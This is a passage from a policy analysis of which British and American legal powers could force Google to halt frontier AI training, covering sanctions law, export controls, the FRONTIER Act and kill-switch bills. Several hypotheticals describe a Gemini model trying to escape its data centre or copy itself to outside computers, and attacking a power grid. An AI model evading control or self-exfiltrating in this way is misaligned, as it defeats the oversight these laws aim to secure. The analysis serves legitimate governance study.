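The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who can test a released model much as any customer can. They need the developer's consent to examine a model before release, use one reserved for the developer's own staff, or remove a model's safeguards to test its full capabilities. Google could therefore decline to give them access to an internal version of Gemini, such as the one that worked on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

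In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Some of the talks took place at a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ministers probably relied on diplomacy because they could not demand the models.

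In the same statement, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Google released Argon to the general public the next day. The institute could not have made Google delay the release until the tests were finished and any problems fixed, though the tests may have been thorough and Google may have fixed problems they revealed.

Voluntary access is still useful to a government considering a halt, because ministers would need evidence of danger to justify emergency regulations or a national security direction, and the institute is their best independent source. But a company with alarming results has a reason to restrict access when the government needs it most. A legal right to inspect internal models would fix this weakness, though it would not give ministers any new power to stop training.

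### The October amendment

The government moved some way towards such a right on 19 October by proposing an amendment to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would consult industry and set the details in later regulations.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described what appears to be the same amendment in much stronger terms. According to Smith, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise them if they refused. If a British energy company used a model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier. Smith objected that the government introduced such a broad power at the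 last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

On Smith's reading, the amendment could apply to Google because British companies in essential sectors use Gemini. It could also bring Google LLC within clause 43 as a critical supplier, making it a much better target for ministers than DeepMind Technologies. This would be the Bill's most important change for Google, but the connection would still depend on a product that British companies use, and no British power station uses an unreleased model in Iowa. Ministers might persuade a court that testing the next model was necessary to protect those customers, but ordering Google to stop developing it would be a much larger step.

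### Burnham's statement

Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

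Two days earlier, Burnham had asked Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Hassabis could give an informed answer, but the Prime Minister's Office did not mention a conversation with Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, who could order a training run to stop.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations. He also promised to pass the Bill and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He did not announce a power to halt training or to make companies accept tests. The compact was still a proposal. It might eventually lead to binding rules, but an agreement on broad principles would not by itself let a British minister give Google an order.

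### The case for and against a shutdown power

Supporters argue that a government should be able to turn off a machine that threatens the public. Westminster Brief reports Sobel's point that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, so a British power would cover many companies besides Google. A specific law could also settle in advance who gives the order and how the operator checks that it is genuine. Under emergency regulations, officials might have to work this out during an attack.

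Kelly argues in the headline that a kill switch solves only half the problem, because British organisations would still depend on foreign technology. Switching off a data centre could also do serious harm, since hospitals and banks may rely on the same building as the dangerous model. A false alarm could cause the kind of disruption the power was meant to prevent. The secure line to the minister would also be a tempting target for hackers.

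Smith worries more about access. Britain has no major developer of general-purpose models, and its cyber defenders need American models to find flaws before attackers do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain can also lose access for reasons outside its control. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, mentioned a recent American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

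The 7 percent figure is stronger evidence against routine inspections than against an emergency power. A company might well delay a release if every new model needed a British test, but it would have little reason to delay one just because ministers could close a data centre during a catastrophe.

The strongest argument against NC12, as far as Gemini is concerned, is that it would have added little. Part 4 would probably let ministers turn off Google's British chips anyway, and neither power would give them a practical way to stop training in Iowa. The most useful part of NC12 was the duty to install the necessary equipment and practise a shutdown, which would make a shutdown order to Waltham Cross much more likely to work. Ministers could probably impose that duty through ordinary regulations under the Bill.

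## What could the US president and federal agencies order?

Federal law gives the president far more power over what leaves the United States than over what happens inside it. An order that cut off DeepMind's London office from Gemini's code and computers could take effect within a day and would probably survive in court. To stop a training run in Ohio, the president would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for sanctions, military supply or wartime communications, and would probably lose the resulting lawsuit. Even so, the order might stay in force for weeks or months before a court blocked it.

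### The emergency sanctions law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. According to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), to use it a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States and declare a national emergency over it. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section then lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer, among much else, of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

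Such an order could take effect the same day. The president must consult Congress first where possible and report to it immediately afterwards, but doesn't need its approval. The emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it. George W. Bush declared an emergency over Zimbabwe in 2003, and successive presidents renewed it for about two decades. To keep emergency powers in force that long, British ministers would have needed to make new regulations every 30 days.

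IEEPA also protects companies that obey orders issued under it. If Google shut down a data centre to comply, its cloud customers could not win damages in an American court for the broken contracts.

The president would first have to show a foreign threat. That would be easy if Chinese spies had copied Gemini's weights. If a Gemini model had tried to escape from a data centre in Iowa, the president might have to argue that copies could spread abroad and attack the United States from there. Judges very rarely overrule a president's finding that a threat exists, and the Supreme Court decided the tariff case without questioning the emergencies Trump had declared. The foreign threat requirement is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the foreign interest requirement.

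IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", so the president cannot use the law to restrict their import or export, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". In 2020 this exemption helped TikTok and some of its users persuade two federal courts to block Trump's first attempt to ban the app. Google could argue that weights are information because they are only a list of numbers. No court seems to have decided the point, and a judge might well see weights as closer to a machine than to a film or a newspaper. The exemption also covers only what crosses the border, so it might protect sending a copy of Gemini to London but not a training run that stays in Iowa.

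### Does the English company supply a foreign interest?

American companies own Google's American data centres and probably the weights inside them. To use IEEPA against these assets, the government would have to find a foreign national with an interest in them. The obvious candidate is DeepMind Technologies, which the Treasury's sanctions rules would treat as a foreign national because it was formed under English law. Those rules also define property broadly enough to include contracts, debts and services.

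DeepMind Technologies clearly has an interest in some property of this kind. It sells research to other Alphabet companies, which owe it hundreds of millions of pounds. The president could freeze those debts and forbid Google LLC to keep buying the research. The order would also have to name Google's main British company, which probably employs most of the London staff.

An interest in Gemini itself is much harder to establish, because DeepMind Technologies probably does not own the results of its research. Being paid to help build Gemini does not by itself make the company a part owner.

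The government's best precedent may be a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an American charity. The charity owned the money, but the court looked at who would benefit from it, and those people were abroad. Government lawyers could similarly argue that DeepMind Technologies benefits from Gemini. The comparison is weak, though, because Gemini exists to make money for Alphabet, while the charity's money was meant for foreigners.

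Alphabet's private contracts could change the answer. If they give DeepMind Technologies a right to use training code that London staff wrote, the company, as a foreign national, has an interest in part of Gemini, and the president could forbid anyone to use that part, even inside the United States. Google could give up the right before an order was issued, but not afterwards, because IEEPA also allows the president to void transfers.

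The government could also argue that Alphabet's foreign shareholders, or the foreign customers who rent its chips, supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. But if a single foreign shareholder were enough, the president could close almost any large public company in America, and the requirement would be meaningless. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the courts would uphold an IEEPA ban on training at Google's American sites. That figure is a guess, and it would be higher if the contracts between Alphabet's companies turned out to favour the English company.

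### What the tariff ruling changed

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Act gives the president nine distinct powers over foreign property, and that raising revenue is not one of them.

A ban on training would not fail for that reason, because "prohibit" is one of the nine. But in a part of the opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, Roberts also wrote that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for such an extraordinary power, even under an emergency statute. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. Roberts counted against Trump the fact that no president had read IEEPA as allowing tariffs in half a century. No president seems to have used it to stop an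 American company's research at home either.

Three votes are not a majority, but the other three justices who ruled against Trump thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs. Google would therefore argue before a court on which six of the nine justices had recently refused to read a large new presidential power into a few words of an old statute.

The same case shows how long a legally doubtful order can stay in force. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs remained in effect until the Supreme Court's decision, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained. By then, importers had paid some of them for about a year. Judges might act faster against an order that closed part of a business, but a halt even half as long would make Google miss a generation of models.

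### Export controls

The president's strongest tool against DeepMind's work in London is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge leave the United States. The Act exempts the department from the usual duty to consult on new rules and denies companies most of the ordinary grounds for challenging regulators in court. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

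Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export two of its most advanced AI chips to China. A letter in April 2025 about another chip led Nvidia to write off about $4.5 billion.

Such a letter would be harder to use against Google's work with London, because the existing rules mostly tie letters to weapons programmes, foreign armies or supercomputers in countries the United States distrusts. Commerce would probably have to change the rules first, which it can do quickly. In January 2020 it put a temporary control on a kind of AI software that analyses satellite images. The control applied to exports to every country except Canada and took effect the day it was published.

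The United States has written a control on model weights but never enforced it. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That much computing would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at ordinary efficiency. The rule exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, including Britain, so Google could still have sent Gemini's weights to London. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule was too complicated and would slow American innovation. Those are political objections that a later president could drop, and the legal power behind the rule remains.

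Export controls also affect staff in America. If an engineer in Mountain View shows controlled source code to a colleague who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. AI laboratories employ many people on temporary work visas, and a strict rule on frontier training code could force Google to take some of its visa holders off Gemini until it had licences for them. This is the only way an export control could directly disrupt work inside an American office, and it would not affect American staff.

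Google would have few ways to challenge an order in court. Its best argument would be free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, used that argument against export controls on encryption code and won in the lower courts, but the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. A court that accepted Bernstein's reasoning might protect a researcher who wanted to publish training code, but it would have less sympathy for Google, which wants to keep its code secret.

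### How Washington could isolate London

Suppose the president decides that British staff should no longer work on Gemini. The same day, the Commerce Department publishes a rule requiring a licence to send frontier weights, training code or unpublished technical knowledge to Britain, and announces that it will refuse every application. Google's administrators in California remove the London teams' access to the code. An employee in Mountain View who explains a new training method to a London colleague on a video call could now be committing a crime.

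The rule would have one gap. Commerce has generally treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export, so a London engineer who only started a job on a cluster in Ohio might not violate the rule. Some members of Congress want to close this gap. But nobody can do much on a Gemini cluster without seeing code or technical results, which the rule would cover.

The president could close it sooner under IEEPA by forbidding Google to give DeepMind Technologies or Google's British company any service connected with frontier training, because their contracts are property in which a foreign national has an interest. The exemption for informational materials would be a smaller problem here than it was for the TikTok ban, because the Treasury has long read it to cover only existing works, not research that somebody is being paid to produce.

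None of this would stop work in America. The clusters would keep running, and citizens and permanent residents in Mountain View would keep their access. London staff could still read published papers and use the public version of Gemini. The British government could use its own export controls to restrict transfers in the other direction, but it could withhold only what engineers in Britain know, while the US government could withhold the code, the newest weights and nearly all the computers.

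The order would probably survive a legal challenge, because these laws are meant to regulate what goes abroad. A more likely obstacle is that Google's lobbyists, the British government and the Pentagon would all object to the president about treating an ally this way.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, but the Trump administration was still using it in October 2026. The Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

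Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objected that administrations of both parties had kept expanding the definition to subsidise favoured industries. A court would probably accept that frontier AI is relevant to national defence, but that would not settle whether the government can use the Act to stop something.

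Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government make a company accept a contract and carry it out before any other work. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to "refrain from taking certain actions". In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without permission.

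The agency banned those exports so that American hospitals could have the masks. Allocation means sending scarce goods where the country needs them most, and an order to leave TPUs idle would not put them to any use. Given the tariff ruling, a judge would probably decide that Congress had not implicitly granted a power to close laboratories in a law about increasing production.

The government could try to get round this by ordering Google to put defence work first on all its TPUs, which would push Gemini off them. That would be closer to the purpose of the Act, but the government would have to find the work and pay for it. At a guessed price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the computing at the seven American sites that Epoch AI has measured would cost about $37 billion a year. The Pentagon would be buying this computing just to keep Google from using it, and Google could carry on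 at sites the order had missed.

The Act's penalties are small. Deliberately disobeying a Title I order can bring up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, about one second of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. The government would instead ask a court for an injunction, which would be much riskier for Google to disobey.

The Act may be more useful for finding out what to stop. It lets the president demand records and inspect premises to study the industries that national defence depends on. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but any president could issue another. Nobody outside Google now has a list of the sites, staff and copies of weights, and the president could use a new order to demand one.

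### Power over wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" in the United States, or take it over in return for compensation. The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war, and the power expires six months after the war or threat ends. Such a proclamation would have been plausible in 2026. In April, according to MeriTalk, the federal appeals court in Washington referred to "an active military conflict" in a ruling about military suppliers.

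Google's fibre-optic links are clearly facilities for wire communication. Cutting the ones between its data centres would interrupt any training run that spanned several sites, but each site could still train a model on its own. Cutting all of a site's connections would also take down Search, Gmail and the services of many companies that rent Google's computers.

A TPU mostly does arithmetic rather than send signals, but the government could argue that section 706 covers a data centre because the legal definition of wire communication includes equipment "incidental to" sending signals. That reasoning would also let the president close any office with a telephone line. No president is known to have used section 706 to shut down any part of the internet. Like the other powers, it is weak here because Congress wrote it for a different purpose.

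### Could the president act without a law?

A president with no statute to rely on could claim that the Constitution itself allows a halt. Harry Truman made a similar claim in 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and on 8 April Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no such power.

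Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's order must rest on an Act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. He put Truman's order in the weakest category. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories during strikes and had decided against it.

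If a president halted Google's training without a statute, the order would probably start in the middle category of Justice Jackson's Youngstown framework, where presidential power is uncertain, because Congress has neither authorised such orders nor forbidden them. A failed bill to create a halting power could weaken the president's case. Google's lawyers would compare it with Congress's 1947 vote against letting the government seize plants in labour disputes, which counted against Truman when the Supreme Court struck down his seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

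A court's response would depend heavily on how immediate the danger was. Truman wanted to prevent a steel shortage that had not yet happened. If the government shut down a Gemini model that was attacking the power grid from a data centre in Oklahoma, few judges would order the government to turn it back on. In another case from 1952, the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots that the US Army had blown up in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese troops. A president therefore has some freedom to destroy dangerous property in an emergency, but that freedom is much less help with a model that might become dangerous next year.

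Truman's order lasted 55 days. A lower court ruled against him after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that ruling while the Supreme Court considered the case. A halt that long could interrupt a whole training run, but it would end the day the president lost the case, and Google would still have its code and its saved copies of the model.

### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

The clearest test of federal pressure on an AI developer involved Anthropic, whose contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Press reports at the time said he also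 threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology immediately, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Both made these announcements in social media posts that cited no legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

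The legal basis came a few days later, on 3 March, when Hegseth signed designations under two laws on government purchasing, the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires the head of an agency to find in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. In urgent cases the agency can tell the company afterwards. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

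The designation barred the department from contracting with Anthropic and barred its contractors from using Claude in department work. It did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to other customers. By the end of October, Anthropic had a site full of Google's TPUs.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the laws required, and got opposite rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives, the law firm A&O Shearman reported. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

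The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation, saying it posed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September, three weeks after the 180 days had run out, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The judges disagreed mainly about the definition of a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law describes it as the risk that somebody may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant spies and saboteurs. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that no bad motive was necessary and pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had already stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that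 the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and not over the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deliberate subversion.

Google has reason to worry about the ruling. CCIA, a trade association of which Google has long been a member, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a means of coercion. Some Google and OpenAI employees had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

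On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

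A designation would hurt Google less than it hurt Anthropic. Google would lose its military AI contracts, and some defence contractors might drop its cloud service to be safe, but most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. The Pentagon would also struggle to justify a designation whose real purpose was to stop training. The Washington court upheld the exclusion of Claude because of restrictions in a product the department was using, whereas an unreleased model in Ohio is not part of any Pentagon system.

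The episode does show how quickly this administration will act against an AI company, whether or not it has a legal basis ready. The formal designation came four days after a social media post. But the administration was punishing Anthropic for putting limits on AI, and it would order a halt only if it wanted such limits.

### Would Trump order a halt?

Trump's statements about the danger of AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind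 China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements are more consistent than they look. By November Trump accepted that AI had dangers, but he had not suggested that any American company should stop developing it, and he kept bringing up China. Halting only Google would give its lead to American and foreign rivals. The chance that he orders a halt in 2027 is probably below 5 percent, unless there is a visible disaster or a deal that also binds Chinese laboratories.

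Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, among others. A task force cannot create powers that its members' agencies lack. Clayton could supply the intelligence needed for an emergency declaration, but he has no authority to close a data centre.

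The FTC has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. The commission can only do this if a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and a contested case can take years. The FTC could conceivably force Google to delete a Gemini model trained on data obtained by deception, but it could not order a deletion just because a model was dangerous.

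Trump could also informally ask Pichai for a short pause. Google depends on federal agencies for permits, contracts and the outcome of competition cases, so Pichai would find it hard to refuse. A request would be faster than using any of the statutes, and nobody would have to show a foreign interest. But nobody outside Google could check that the pause was real, and Google could end it whenever it judged that Trump had lost interest.

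## What could Congress and the US states add?

Congress could give a federal agency clear authority to stop an AI company's training inside the United States, which presidents now lack. The main bill on frontier AI would do this, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Three states have frontier AI laws, which require companies to publish and report information but do not let anyone halt a training run. The states that host Google's data centres could also use older powers over electricity, water and emergencies to close a building, but this would probably not end a training run.

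### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a co-sponsor. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This power would cover training as well as release. Had the bill been law, the secretary could have stopped Google from using an unreleased Gemini for the number theory project.

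The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident would have to involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The secretary could act before the model had done any of this.

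The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Government lawyers could argue that a risk is present as soon as it exists, even if the harm is a year away. Google would reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

The largest developers, which would certainly include Google, would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the auditor could see unredacted company records at any time and would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable right of access to Google.

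Suppose an auditor finds that a Gemini model being trained across Iowa and Ohio has tried to copy itself to outside computers. The secretary could serve Google with a provisional order the same day, without a hearing if the danger left no time for one. Google would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. In the meantime, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds.

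A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a fresh finding. A year-long halt would take one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, while in Britain it would take 13 sets of emergency regulations. Google could challenge a final order only in the federal courts in Washington, which would apply a test that usually favours the government.

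The order would bind Google's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it, so Google could not lawfully move the run to London or hand the model to Discovery Loop to finish. A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, which is about 15 minutes of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

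Google might argue that a half-trained model fell outside the bill because it had not yet used 10^26 operations. That defence would not last long, because Pryor could do that much computing in about five days if it has the capacity Epoch AI estimates.

A bigger gap is that each order would cover only particular models, modified versions of them, and later models trained largely on their outputs. Google could still train a new model from random weights, using the same code and chips, as long as it kept the forbidden model's outputs out of the training data. The secretary could add the new model to the order only by showing that it was dangerous too. The FRONTIER Act would thus be a good way to stop one Gemini model, but not Google DeepMind's frontier work as a whole.

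The July text would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still cut off London to prevent spying, but could no longer stretch the emergency sanctions law to stop a dangerous training run in Ohio. That attempt would probably fail in court anyway, so this looks like a good trade for a government that wants to be able to order a halt.

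### The bills that followed

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger bills now compete with it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

One rival is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The other, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An approval requirement alone would still let Google train a model and use it internally while waiting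 for approval.

Other members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would fit well with the FRONTIER Act, because an order to stop is more effective if the company has practised stopping.

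Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most far-reaching bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Of these proposals, only this one would set a lasting limit on what Google could build, but its effect would depend heavily on whether the law counted Gemini's next version as a superintelligence.

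None of this is close to becoming law. In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for a vote on the Sanders bill or on two others, from John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act that month as pending in a House committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump would have to sign any bill that passed, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. As a guess, there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a federal power to stop training becomes law by the end of 2027, though a serious accident would raise the odds a lot.

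### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

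The draft bill's threshold for harm resembled the FRONTIER Act's. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) described it as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. But the draft's list of dangers was shorter than the Act's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) listed only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

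The main difference was that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model and leaves Google to go to court afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

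With the Gemini model that tried to copy itself, the evaluators would have had 72 hours to report the danger. Government lawyers would then have had to build their own case from evidence mostly held by Google, while the run continued. Google could also have argued that the draft did not cover training, since Bot Mutiny described a power to block a model's "release or use". Even a fast court might have taken weeks to hear experts on both sides, and the run could have ended by then.

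There is a serious argument for requiring a judge's order first. The Pentagon punished Anthropic within days of a contract dispute, so the company has good reason to fear an official who can close its laboratory by letter. A judge's order would also have been harder for Google to challenge. But for a training run that lasts weeks, an immediate order with quick review afterwards is much more likely to work. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

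### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to Google because the company trains models with more than 10^26 operations and earns over $500 million a year. Google must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, so California should learn something about unreleased versions of Gemini. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

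New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require a similar framework and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Later violations can bring fines of $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

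None of the three lets a state order a halt. The fines are also tiny for Google, which earned $1 million about every 90 seconds in 2024. Two of these states considered going further. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous one. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed in negotiations.

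California is now reconsidering. On 18 November 2026 Newsom's office recommended mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* grouped these recommendations with the federal proposals to allow emergency shutdowns, and warned that officials had not defined what evidence would justify a shutdown or tested how to carry one out. Newsom leaves office in January, so any law will depend on the legislature and his successor.

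### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on the department winning those cases.

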